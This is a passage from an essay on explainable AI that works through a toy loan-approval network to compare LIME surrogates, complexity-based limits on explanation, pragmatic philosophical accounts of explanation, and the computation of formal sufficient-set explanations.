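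Most of these cases involve tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. COMPAS is weak evidence about deep learning, because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin points out, its documentation suggests it would be readable if it were not secret. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on. But the comparison happens in a layer at the end of an ordinary deep network, and the earlier layers are no easier to read than before.

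A new, readable model also can't explain a decision that the old one has already made, because two equally accurate models can produce different results for the same person. Rudin's advice is good for someone choosing a model, but an applicant whom the bank has refused still needs an explanation of the network that the bank used.

### How LIME builds an approximation

The best-known way to produce such an account is LIME, the surrogate method that Chu and colleagues compared with their exact formulas. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, accepts that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. The paper requires only that an explanation be faithful near the input being explained.

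LIME first divides the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many variants of the input by switching off some parts at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the network on each variant. Each variant receives a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME picks a limited number of parts and fits a weighted sum of them to the network's outputs. The fit minimises

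the sum, over all variants, of weight × (network's output − surrogate's output)².

For the applicant (1,1,1), switching a feature off means setting it to 0. There are only eight variants, so we can use each once instead of sampling, and fit the score directly. If all eight count equally, as they do when σ is very large, the best fit is 4x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 4. If each switched-off feature instead divides a variant's weight by three, the best fit is 6x1 + 3x2 + 3x3 − 6.5.

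| Applicant | Network's score | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, nearer variants count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| (1,1,0) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (1,0,1) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (1,0,0) | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0,1,1) | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0,1,0) | −2 | −2 | −3.5 |
| (0,0,1) | −2 | −2 | −3.5 |
| (0,0,0) | −2 | −4 | −6.5 |

The equal-weight surrogate gets all eight decisions right, since the bank approves only scores above 0, but it gets four of the eight scores wrong, each by 2 points. Its R², the share of the variation in the scores that it accounts for, is 0.75. One of the wrong scores belongs to (1,1,1), the applicant the surrogate is meant to explain. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) reports the same fault in a test of LIME on a model made of many decision trees, where the surrogate's prediction did not always equal the model's, even at the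 input being explained.

The surrogate's eight correct decisions also overstate how closely it matches the network. For an applicant at (0.7, 0.7, 0), the surrogate gives 0.2, which means approval, but the network gives −0.4, so the bank refuses. If we count all possible applicants equally, the network approves 28% of them. The surrogate approves 50%, made up of that same 28% and another 22% whom the network refuses.

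No other weighted sum could avoid errors of this size. In any weighted sum, with or without a constant, the scores for (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) add up to the same total as the scores for (1,0,0) and (0,1,1), because each pair contains one 1 and one 0 for every feature. The network's totals are 4 for the first pair and −4 for the second. Since these differ by 8 points, the surrogate's errors on the four inputs must add up to at least 8 points, so at least one score must be wrong by 2 points or more.

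We can still choose where the errors fall. If we weight nearer variants more heavily, the error at (1,1,1) drops from 2 points to 0.5, but the error at (0,0,0) rises from 2 to 4.5. As we keep reducing the weight of distant variants, the surrogate approaches 8x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 10, which is the exact formula for the region around (1,1,1). It does so in this example because switching off one feature takes the applicant only to the edge of that region, where the formula still holds. In a large network with tiny regions, deleting a word may cross many regions.

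Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a general version of this. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, all fit a weighted sum to the model over some neighbourhood of the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. Readable models of a given type have a smallest achievable worst-case error over all inputs. Any explanation of that type that is accurate in one neighbourhood is off by at least that much somewhere in another. For weighted sums and the loan network, that minimum is 2 points. Looking for the best surrogate is therefore pointless without specifying the inputs. When the network itself belongs to the readable type, the minimum is zero and the theorem sets no limit on accuracy. Han and colleagues propose testing any method by whether it recovers the model exactly in that case.

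Approximate explanations can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Finding such a large fault did not require the exact weight of each word.

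### Error plus size

Søgaard, who traced the difficulty of reading networks to their size, describes the whole business of explaining them as a minimisation. We look for the explanation that makes

error + λ × size

as small as possible, where λ is the amount of error we are willing to accept to make the explanation one unit shorter. He takes the idea from research on summarising texts, in which shorter and freer summaries tend to contain more sentences that the original does not support. Ribeiro and colleagues state LIME's goal in the same form. Rudin uses a very similar formula to choose readable models, but there the error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. In Søgaard's formula it is the distance from the network, right or wrong.

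We can work this out for the loan network's eight corner inputs, measuring error as the average squared difference from the network's score and size as the number of features. A constant score of 0 uses no features and has an error of 8. Using income alone (4x1 − 2) reduces the error to 4, adding savings reduces it to 3, and using all three features reduces it to 2. If λ is below 1, the best explanation uses all three features. Between 1 and 4, income alone is best, although that surrogate wrongly approves (1,0,0). Above 4, the constant is best, but it doesn't explain anything. The formula makes explicit how much accuracy we give up for brevity, but we still have to choose λ.

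It also leaves open what an explanation may be made of, which can matter more than λ. If we allow products of two features, then −2 + 4x1x2 + 4x1x3 matches all eight scores exactly. In words, the score is −2, plus 4 for income together with savings, plus 4 for income together with a guarantor. This explanation has only two terms and no error at the corners, so it beats all the weighted sums for every λ below 4. (Between the corners it is approximate again, and gives −0.04 at (0.7, 0.7, 0) instead of −0.4.) The weighted sums had errors because each feature had to contribute separately, and a reader may well find the products easier to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit in LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone is not in any particular patch.

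So is there an error that no choice of vocabulary could remove?

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns Rudin's dilemma into a theorem that measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that gives f's output for every input. A function that always returns "no" has a very short program, while a function whose outputs follow no pattern needs a program that lists them. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because we can add a translator of fixed length. No program can calculate K for every function, so K is more useful in proofs than in measurements.

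Rao defines an explanation of a model f as a readable function g that takes the same inputs and approximates f. By the complexity gap theorem, g and f give different outputs for at least one input if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that g agreed with f on every input. Then g and f would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. K(f) could not then be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. (The argument works even without the allowance c.)

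This argument is more general than the one about weighted sums because the measure doesn't restrict vocabulary. It is also less informative, since its conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions.

One limit of the theorem is that K measures the length of the shortest program, not the number of weights. Suppose we add a thousand pairs of neurons to the loan network, and in each pair one neuron adds exactly what the other subtracts. The network now has thousands of parameters, but its outputs and complexity have not changed. The original loan network explains the larger one exactly, and is far shorter than a list of the larger network's weights. So the theorem does not imply that an exact explanation must be as long as the network. Nobody knows how far a real network could be compressed without changing any output. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 95% of parameters with only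 a small loss of performance, but that loss means some outputs have changed, and a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left.

The theorem also does not show how often the simpler function is wrong. Suppose the bank adds an exception and refuses one applicant whose income is a particular decimal with a thousand random digits. Writing down those digits takes about 3,300 bits, so the complexity of the bank's procedure rises sharply. The old loan network is now much simpler than the new procedure and, as the theorem requires, gives a different output, but only for a single input that will probably never occur.

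Rao tries to quantify the error. One result is that the worst error is at least the smallest possible distance between a correct output and any different output. For yes-or-no decisions, this only restates that there is at least one mistake. For scores, two different outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the smallest distance is 0 and the bound holds for any error.

Another result concerns functions that assign a random yes or no to each of the 2^n combinations of n yes-or-no inputs. Rao's counting argument shows that, for almost any such function, an explanation up to about 18% as long as the complete table of answers errs on at least a quarter of the combinations. Rao claims the same for explanations nearly as long as the table, but this is false, because an explanation that stores 90% of the table and answers "no" to everything else would err on only about 5% of the combinations. The result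 has little to do with trained networks, because any network that a computer can store is extremely regular compared with a random function. With 784 black-or-white pixels, the table has 2^784 entries, while a network with a million parameters fits in a file of some 32 million bits.

### Explanations of a neighbourhood

An explanation can be much simpler if it has to cover only the inputs near the one in question. Rao shows this for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. We can describe such a function to within an error δ by dividing the input space into small cells and recording one value for each, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Within a distance δ/L of the input in question, a single value is enough.

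In the loan network, L is about 9.8. With an allowed error of half a point, Rao's method needs 17 divisions along each input, or 4,913 cells, to cover all applicants. Around (1,1,1) it needs only the number 6, which is correct to within half a point for everyone at a distance of up to 0.05. (For larger neighbourhoods Rao also claims a very short description, but the proof relies on a program that returns the right value for each cell without storing the values, so it is not convincing.)

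These figures describe one crude method and do not show what every explanation requires. The four formulas cover every applicant without error and fit in a small table. The number 6 is also not much of an explanation, since it leaves out income, savings and guarantors.

A local formula shows how the score responds to each feature near one input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that what we can infer from it about other inputs depends on what we already know about the model. If the model could be any polynomial, its output and slopes at one input tell us nothing about its decisions elsewhere, because some polynomial has that same output and those slopes and also produces any decisions we choose for a finite list of other inputs. If we know that the slopes are bounded and change smoothly, the same information does rule out some possibilities. LIME's output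 includes no such guarantee about the slopes, so a reader has to get it elsewhere.

### Whether every task has a readable model

Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require an unreadable model, though she has not come across such a task. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that many tasks require one for good performance. They prove that four things cannot all hold: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. This result applies to readable explanations because they have to be short, though not every short explanation is readable.

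Their measure of a task's complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right answer when given the question. Leaving out comparatively small terms, their inequality is

log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task.

Perplexity is a standard measure of language model performance, and is high when a model gives low probabilities to the answers that actually occur. The explanation must be complete enough for a fixed program to use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer to any question. If the right-hand side is large, either the AI performs badly or the explanation is long. This also applies to a readable model that serves as its own explanation, so it bears on Rudin's proposal.

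Suzuki and Wang also show that a more obvious measure, the complexity of the whole distribution of questions and answers, would not work. For example, if a coin's probability of heads is one half plus a tiny amount with a million random digits, the exact distribution is very complex. But someone who uses the very short explanation "the coin is fair" will predict the flips almost as well as anyone can.

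The inequality is weak when answers are short, as in Rudin's examples. A program can simply contain the answer, so a task's complexity can never be much greater than the length of a typical answer. That length may be millions of bits for a system that generates images, but it is a single bit for one that approves loans or predicts arrests, where the inequality can be satisfied without any explanation. Rudin may therefore be right about credit and bail even if nobody ever finds a readable model that generates images.

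### True statements that leave things out

Suzuki and Wang advise people to give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the purpose at hand. They then say that explanations will remain unfaithful, which confuses leaving something out with getting it wrong.

Rao's theorem applies only to explanations that give an output for every input. It does not apply to the statement that every applicant with no income scores −2, because that statement gives no score for applicants who have an income. Sufficient sets, which list features that guarantee a decision whatever values the other features take, also yield exact statements that cover only some inputs.

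The comparison with summaries supports the same conclusion. A half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* omits nearly everything in the book, as Søgaard says, but every sentence in it can still be true. Short summaries often do contain false sentences, but that is because of how people and programs write them.

Páez cites Rudin's dilemma to show that surrogates are always false, and so fail Erasmus and colleagues' requirement that everything in an explanation be true. Páez would relax that requirement and let a surrogate be "true enough" for its purpose. The dilemma holds for surrogates of unreadable networks, because a surrogate makes a claim about every input it covers. But explaining why the bank refused (0,1,1) doesn't require a surrogate, since the statement about income is short and exact. Neither theorem guarantees that an equally short statement exists for a typical output of a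 large network.

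## The case that explanation is relative to a question and an audience

The bank refused the applicant (0,1,1) because anyone with no income scores −2, whatever else they have. This explanation is short and exact, and it helps an applicant who wonders whether more savings would have made a difference. It doesn't help a manager who wants to know why the bank now refuses such people when the network it used last year approved them. People who think explanation is relative consider such cases normal, but they disagree about how much an explanation also depends on who is asking.

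### The parts of a why-question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this view its best-known form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that the wording alone seldom settles which question is meant. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, illustrates this with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?", where a good answer under one emphasis is a bad answer under another. If the stress falls on "Adam", a good answer is that nobody else was there, but if it falls on "apple", a good answer is that there was also pie and Adam is watching his diet.

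Van Fraassen analyses a why-question into a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class is the set of possibilities the questioner has in mind, one of which is the topic. The relevance relation determines what kind of thing counts as a reason, such as a cause or a purpose. An answer then has the form

P, rather than the other members of X, because A,

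where P is the topic, X is the contrast class and A is something relevant in the required way. The answer is true only if P and A are true and the other members of X are false. If P is false, the question doesn't arise. Nobody can explain why the bank refused (0.6, 1, 0), because it approved that loan.

Hempel's model relates a theory to a fact, and van Fraassen adds a context. This gives him an unusual response to the problem of the flagpole, whose height we can deduce from its shadow but apparently not explain that way. He tells a story about a man who built a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace. Someone who asks about the builder's purpose can learn from the shadow why the tower is that tall. (One may object that the builder's wish for such a shadow does the explaining, and not the shadow itself.)

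### One refusal, asked about by different people

Take the applicant at (0.7, 0.7, 0), whom the bank refuses with a score of −0.4.

The applicant asks why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and wants only facts about their own finances. The answer is that their income and savings add up to 1.4, but without a guarantor the total must be above 1.5. Either savings above 0.8 or a guarantor with a value above 0.4 would have been enough.

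A developer checking the network may have the same topic and alternative in mind, but counts only the network's parts as relevant. The answer for the developer is that h1 contributed 1.6 points, h2 contributed nothing and the final bias subtracted 2. The bank would have approved the loan if the bias had been −1.5, but the applicant can do nothing with this information.

An auditor notices that the bank approved (0.6, 1, 0), an applicant with a lower income, and asks why it refused this applicant and not that one. The contrast class now consists of the refusal of this applicant, which happened, and the refusal of the other, which did not. The answer is that the network gives income and savings equal weight when there is no guarantor, so this applicant's 0.3 less in savings outweighs their 0.1 more in income.

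All these answers are true, but each would leave the other two people unsatisfied. Anyone who has the network's equations can still work out all the answers. Räz points out more generally that a complete description of what a model does entails the answers to all questions about particular alternatives, so we don't need separate answers if we can grasp the description. We can grasp the loan network's four formulas, so it matters little there that explanation is relative to a question and an audience. It matters much more for a large network, whose full description is unreadable, because the question determines which small part of it anyone will look at.

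### Contrast and selection in everyday explanation

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) brought these ideas to many researchers in explainable AI. Miller reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and other social sciences on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another and don't expect a complete list of causes. They pick out one or two causes, often because these are unusual or because someone could have acted differently.

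Räz agrees that contrasts are useful but denies that every explanation needs one. An applicant may ask which input led to the refusal. If they learn that the bank recorded their income as 0 by mistake, they have part of the explanation without comparing anything. When a model is simple enough, a description of the whole model fully answers the open question of why it made a prediction.

A contrast can also exclude the thing that most needs explaining. Much work in explainable AI looks for the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the decision. This takes the network for granted and leaves it to the applicant to change. Räz points out that the applicant might prefer to ask why the bank used this model and not another, especially if Rudin is right that a readable one would have been as accurate. People can ask for contrasts between models, sets of training data or training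 methods as well as between inputs. (Some technical methods build a contrast between inputs into their arithmetic by measuring every feature against a reference input, or baseline.)

### Explanation as a means to understanding

Van Fraassen makes explanation relative mainly to a question, while other pragmatic accounts also make it relative to what a particular audience understands. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson's "explanatory pragmatism" (2022) holds that to explain something is to communicate information that helps an audience understand it in the way the audience's purposes require. They apply this to a medical model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. Their framework usefully exposes hidden disagreements about purposes. Two people who argue about whether such a model is explainable may agree about everything it does and disagree only about what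 doctors or families need to know.

Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and talk about understanding. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, describe his earlier position, from a 2019 paper. He argued that nobody can explain a black box in the traditional sense, which requires truth. But he thought an approximate model can still help us understand it, just as an engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed using Newton's physics, which is strictly speaking false.

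His later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, adds a test of understanding, which is whether people can successfully use what they know. What counts as success depends on their task. He borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt about a student who correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand how. People who understand a system can say what would happen if something changed, and can often repair, improve or exploit it. We can observe whether they succeed, while a feeling of understanding may mislead.

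By this test, Páez prefers surrogates that cover the whole network, such as a short list of rules, to methods that report one change that would have reversed a decision. He objects that those methods show how to change the output but not why it changes, and that many of them rest on the false assumption that each input can vary while the others stay the same. Suppose the applicant at (0.7, 0.7, 0) would save half of any extra income. Raising income by about 0.07 would then be enough for approval, although the network requires an increase of more than 0.1 if savings stay the same. This difference matters for advising the applicant, but the statement about the 0.1 requirement is still true of the network, which responds only to the figures on the form, however they came about.

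Páez's reason for not requiring truth is also weaker for neural networks than for other sciences. He argues that we cannot verify many claims about what would have happened, so understanding based on such claims cannot require truth. But we can check such claims about a network by rerunning it with, for example, a different income as input. His argument may hold for the climate, since nobody can rerun the last century with less carbon dioxide.

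A person can also succeed with a false model. Someone who relied on the equal-weight surrogate, 4x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 4, would pass any test of the eight corner cases but would wrongly expect the bank to approve (0.7, 0.7, 0). Páez could reply that understanding comes in degrees and that this person understands the network well enough for the eight cases. That seems reasonable, but it means a claim to understand a network needs a stated range of inputs, just as an exact explanation does.

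### Explaining machines as people explain each other

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that critics of approximate explanations demand more from machines than from people. Suppose a town council bans tall buildings. It could publish scans of its members' brains during the vote, but it is much more useful to say that the members want to preserve the area's recreational facilities and believe the ban will protect them. Nobody complains that this explanation leaves out the neurons. Zerilli thinks we should by default expect the same kind of explanation from a network that takes an official's place, although he allows for exceptions. He considers only explanations that help people judge whether a decision was justified.

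Zerilli bases this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We could in principle predict a chess computer's moves by tracing its electrons or reading its code, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and to expect one of the best available moves. Zerilli claims only that treating networks this way helps us predict and interpret what they do, not that they literally believe anything.

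Such an explanation has to be brief, refer to something like beliefs and desires, and let us predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance. It does not have to match the computation. For the loan network, we might say that the bank wants borrowers who will repay and believes that income is not enough security without savings or a guarantor.

These conditions are too permissive. "The bank believes that nobody will repay" is even shorter, and it correctly predicts the decision for the 72% of possible applicants whom the network refuses, while a coin toss would be right half the time. We could require an explanation to beat the best constant guess, but this is harder than it sounds. The equal-weight surrogate agrees with the network on only 78% of all applicants, compared with 72% for the constant guess.

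Zerilli also gives a real example, a risk assessment tool with 137 variables. He reports that people could predict its scores from just age and previous convictions. But the study he cites, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, found that a model with those two features predicts new arrests about as accurately as the tool does, not that it predicts the tool's scores. Two equally accurate models can disagree about many individuals, so the study doesn't show that a few simple beliefs capture how the tool behaves.

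The comparison with people may also support the opposite conclusion, that we should ask more of explanations of networks. Zerilli admits that the reasons people give may be poor guides to why they acted. We tolerate this partly because we can't rerun an official's decision with one fact changed, as we can with a network.

### Approximations as idealisations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, also makes explanation relative to an audience. He calls a model explainable to someone if it comes with an explanation that enables that person to understand its decisions. He mainly wants to defend methods such as LIME against the charge that they only provide rationalisations. Boris Babic and colleagues, who study AI in health care, made this charge in 2021 and called the result "ersatz understanding".

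As Fleisher restates the charge, surrogates probably provide no significant understanding because they compute a different function from the network and sometimes give different outputs. He accepts that surrogates have both faults but denies that this prevents understanding, because many good scientific models have the same faults.

One example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to the amount of gas n and its temperature T (R is a constant). The model behind it treats molecules as tiny elastic balls that never attract each other. No such molecules exist, and physicists have a more accurate equation, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases. Another example is the model biologists use to explain why vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed. In this model, pairs of bats play a repeated game within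 an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction so that we can see how returning favours pays off in the long run.

Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher argues that LIME's errors have the same benefits. They make the model simple enough to follow, and they set the influence of unimportant features to zero, which shows that we can ignore them. They also direct attention to small changes near the input, the kind an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

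The loan network shows how the signal can mislead. The surrogate that uses income alone, 4x1 − 2, gives savings and guarantor zero weight. For the applicant (1,1,1), each zero looks harmless, because if only savings or only the guarantor were missing, the score would be 2 and the bank would still approve the loan. If both were missing, the score would be −2 and the bank would refuse, but the surrogate would still give 2. A physicist knows that molecules attract each other and at what pressures this starts to matter, but someone who sees only the surrogate can't tell when the zeros stop being harmless.

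Knoks and Raleigh raise a general problem with simplified explanations of networks. When scientists simplify a physical process, they choose what to leave out and usually have some idea of how much it matters. But we don't know how a network gets from input to output, so we can't tell when an omitted feature will matter. Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher that nothing in principle rules out understanding through surrogates, but they want a principled way to tell a useful simplification from an oversimplification. They doubt that asking laypeople, as Miller's work might suggest, would provide one.

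In reply to a similar worry, Fleisher argues that we also know bat evolution and the climate only through models, and judge those models by how well they predict. Surrogates are easier to judge in one respect, because we can run the network on as many inputs as we like and count how often the surrogate disagrees with it. He concedes that current methods often fail. LIME and a related method called SHAP may pick out different features as the most important for the same decision, and people can deliberately build models that fool some of these methods. So he argues that surrogates can help us understand a network, but leaves open how often they do.

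### Keeping explanation apart from understanding

Erasmus and colleagues expect pragmatists to object that a list of a network's weights is not an explanation, because hardly anyone would understand the output better after reading it. They give three reasons to resist this objection. Their view already allows several kinds of explanation, so we can choose the kind that suits our aims without making explanation depend on those aims. The traditional accounts also share a simple structure, in which one thing explains another by some process, and pragmatists only add to it. Most importantly, they separate explanation from understanding and argue that complexity harms understanding rather than explanation.

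The first two reasons are about convenience, and a pragmatist could accept them without giving up pragmatism. The third shows that the distinction is useful, but not which of the two things it separates should be called "explanation". Their claim that people can explain things they do not understand is unlikely to persuade pragmatists such as Fleisher, who start from the idea that explanations are meant to provide understanding.

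Knoks and Raleigh agree with a related objection from the philosopher Juan Durán. Different people need different information, but Durán thinks this concerns how we give explanations, not what an explanation is. He accuses researchers of confusing the two, and Knoks and Raleigh think Miller's paper makes this mistake.

Neither objection does much to weaken van Fraassen's view, because his contrast class doesn't depend on how clever or well trained the audience is. The auditor may perfectly understand the full deduction of the refused applicant's score, but it doesn't answer the auditor's question because it leaves out the other applicant. The answer requires deductions of both scores and a comparison between them. So even if we separate explanation from understanding completely, explanations remain relative to questions.

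### Whether the answer is relative too

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected to van Fraassen in 1987 that if the questioner can choose what counts as relevant, anything can explain anything. An applicant who believes in astrology could count the position of Mars as relevant, and a true statement about Mars would then answer the question of why the bank refused the loan. Räz regards such radical dependence on the person as one of two threats to the objectivity of explanations, and rejects it. If we ask which nearby inputs would have reversed a decision, a good answer has to draw on where the network's decisions change, which the questioner's beliefs or mood cannot alter. We can check directly that the loan network's score depends on the applicant's savings and not on the position of Mars.

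Once we have fixed the question, its answer can be exactly true or false. Suppose the applicant at (0.7, 0.7, 0) asks what savings would have been enough if nothing else had changed. "Anything above 0.8" is true, and "anything above 0.75" is false, whoever asks. Fixing the question may also require choosing a measure of distance, as when the applicant asks for the nearest application that the bank would have approved. With ordinary straight-line distance, that application lies just past (0.75, 0.75, 0). If we count a change in income as twice as far as an equal change in savings, it lies just past (0.72, 0.78, 0). Páez complains that there is no principled way to choose the measure. This is a fair complaint about the question, but each answer is still exact for its own measure.

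The other threat Räz identifies is loss of truth. An explanation has to be both factual and graspable, and these requirements are in tension. He denies that the full history of a network's output explains the output, because nobody could take it in. For Erasmus and colleagues, its length would not stop it from being an explanation. Making an explanation graspable usually requires idealisation, which Räz thinks always gives up some truth. He accepts this as normal in science, provided that people label idealisations as such, but warns that later users often omit the labels.

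People who hold that explanation is relative disagree about factivity, the requirement that everything in an explanation be true. Van Fraassen holds that an answer is true only if the reason it gives is true, although the theory behind it need only fit what we can observe. Páez does not require factivity for understanding and asks only that a surrogate model be true enough for its purpose. Zerilli does not require it either, as long as the explanation predicts well. Fleisher drops the requirement for the surrogate but not for everything we conclude from it. If a bank says it refused an applicant because their income was too low, he insists that income must really have driven the decision. Räz wants to keep as much truth as people can grasp.

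Explanations can answer different questions without giving up truth, but it is harder to keep them true for audiences with limited time and training. As Räz notes, an expert and a layperson may ask the same question and still need different answers. A rough version may mislead the layperson if we don't say how it differs from the full one, but listing every difference brings back the detail we wanted to spare them. Räz suggests having an expert guide each person through the differences that matter to them, which would work better than a standard summary but cost much more. The refused applicant at (0.7, 0.7, 0) needs no such guide, because "you needed either more income, more savings or a strong enough guarantor" is short and true.

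## Whether exact statements about single predictions can be computed

The loan network is small enough that we can see the bank refuses anyone with no income. For larger networks, researchers in formal explainability use computers to search for such statements and prove them. A proof covers every input in a stated range, unlike LIME's estimates, which come from a sample.

### Sufficient sets

The usual aim is to find a sufficient set, a list of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take within the range. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that diagnoses flu in a patient who sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kg and is 40 years old. If sneezing and headache form a sufficient set, the network diagnoses flu in every patient with those two symptoms, at any weight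 and any age.

More formally, suppose the network gives the input v the decision c. A set S of features is sufficient if

every input x in the range with x_i = v_i for each feature i in S also gets the decision c.

The set of all features always passes this test but is uninformative, so researchers look for a minimal set, which fails the test if any feature is removed. They call this set an abductive explanation. It explains only the decision, since the score may still vary.

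The standard procedure is the deletion algorithm, which Gomes and colleagues take from work that Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and João Marques-Silva published in 2019:

1. Fix every feature at its present value.
2. Free one feature, so that it may take any value in its range.
3. Ask a solver, a program that can prove such things, whether any input that is now possible changes the decision. If one does, fix the feature again. If none does, leave it free.
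4. Go on to the next feature, until each has had its turn.

For the applicant (1,1,1), each feature can range from 0 to 1, and we free the guarantor first. With income and savings at 1, the score is 2 + 4x3, which is never below 2, so the guarantor stays free. If we also free savings, the applicant could be (1,0,0), whom the bank refuses, so we fix savings again. If we free income instead, the applicant could be (0,1,0), whom the bank also refuses, so we fix income again. That leaves income and savings as the sufficient set, meaning the bank approves anyone with the top value on both, with or without a guarantor. If we had freed savings first, the same steps would have given income and guarantor, which is equally correct.

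Each feature needs to be tested only once. Freeing more features only adds possible inputs, so a counterexample that was the reason for keeping a feature fixed is still possible later.

To answer the question in step 3 for a ReLU network, the solver gives each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron's input is above 0 and 0 if it is not. Each combination of values for these variables corresponds to one linear formula, as in the four rows of the loan network's table. The solver then looks for an input that fits one of the combinations, that has the same values for the fixed features, and that leads to a different decision.

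### The range is part of the answer

If the applicant's values can only vary between 0.8 and 1, the lowest possible score is 2.8, at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), so no feature has to be fixed and the minimal sufficient set is empty. If the values can go down to 0.3, income alone is sufficient, because with income at 1 the score can't fall below 0.4. Each of these answers is exact for the range it assumes but wrong for a wider range.

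The range down to 0.3 also shows that a minimal set need not be the smallest. If we free income first, the algorithm ends with savings and guarantor. We can't drop either of them, but income alone would have been enough.

The choice of range matters just as much in real networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) computed sufficient sets for a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images with 784 pixels each. The sets contained 59 pixels on average when each pixel outside the set could change by up to 0.007, and 219 when it could change by up to 0.012. A small set therefore doesn't show that a decision is simple unless we know how far the other pixels could change.

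### Why the search is hard

Even a single solver query can take very long, because determining whether some input in the range changes the decision is NP-complete. Running the network on such an input quickly confirms that it changes the decision, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A network with N ReLU neurons may have 2^N combinations of active and inactive neurons to consider, and the deletion algorithm needs a separate query for each feature.

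Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a proof by Barceló and colleagues that for neural networks this problem is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class above NP. The problem is to decide whether some set of at most k features can be held fixed so that no input in the range changes the decision. Even a proposed set can't be checked quickly, because checking it is the hard problem we started with. For decision trees, finding a minimal set is quick, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard.

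Requiring the decision to stay the same for only, say, 95% of inputs instead of all of them makes the problem harder in one respect, because fixing another feature can then lower the guarantee. The refused applicant (1,0,0) gives an example if we count the loan network's eight corner inputs equally. With nothing fixed, the bank refuses five of the eight, or 62.5%. If we fix income at 1, it refuses only one of the remaining four, or 25%. Suppose we want a guarantee of 60% and the algorithm tries to free savings, then the guarantor, then income. It keeps the first two fixed, since freeing either alone lowers the figure to 50%, and then frees income. It ends with two features fixed, although the guarantee also holds with none fixed.

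Bassan and colleagues prove that no fast method can always find a minimal set of this weaker kind for neural networks, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe. Under the same condition, no fast method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size.

They also prove that a related problem about averages is easy. The problem is to find a minimal set of features that settles the decision with a high enough probability, averaged over a fixed list of inputs. Fixing another feature never lowers this average, so a deletion algorithm finds such a set in reasonable time for any network that is quick to run. The result is useful to an auditor but may mislead an applicant. Averaged over the loan network's corners, income alone settles the decision with a probability of 81%, but for the applicant (1,0,0) the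 probability is 25%.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't settle whether exact statements are hard to compute for the networks people train. Only experiments can show how well the methods work on those networks.

### Estimating ranges before calling the solver

Gomes and colleagues avoid most calls to the solver by first calculating a range for each neuron. For instance, with income and savings fixed at 1 and the guarantor free, h1 is 1 and h2 lies between 0 and 1, so z lies between 2 and 6. Every value in that range means approval, so we can free the guarantor without calling the solver.

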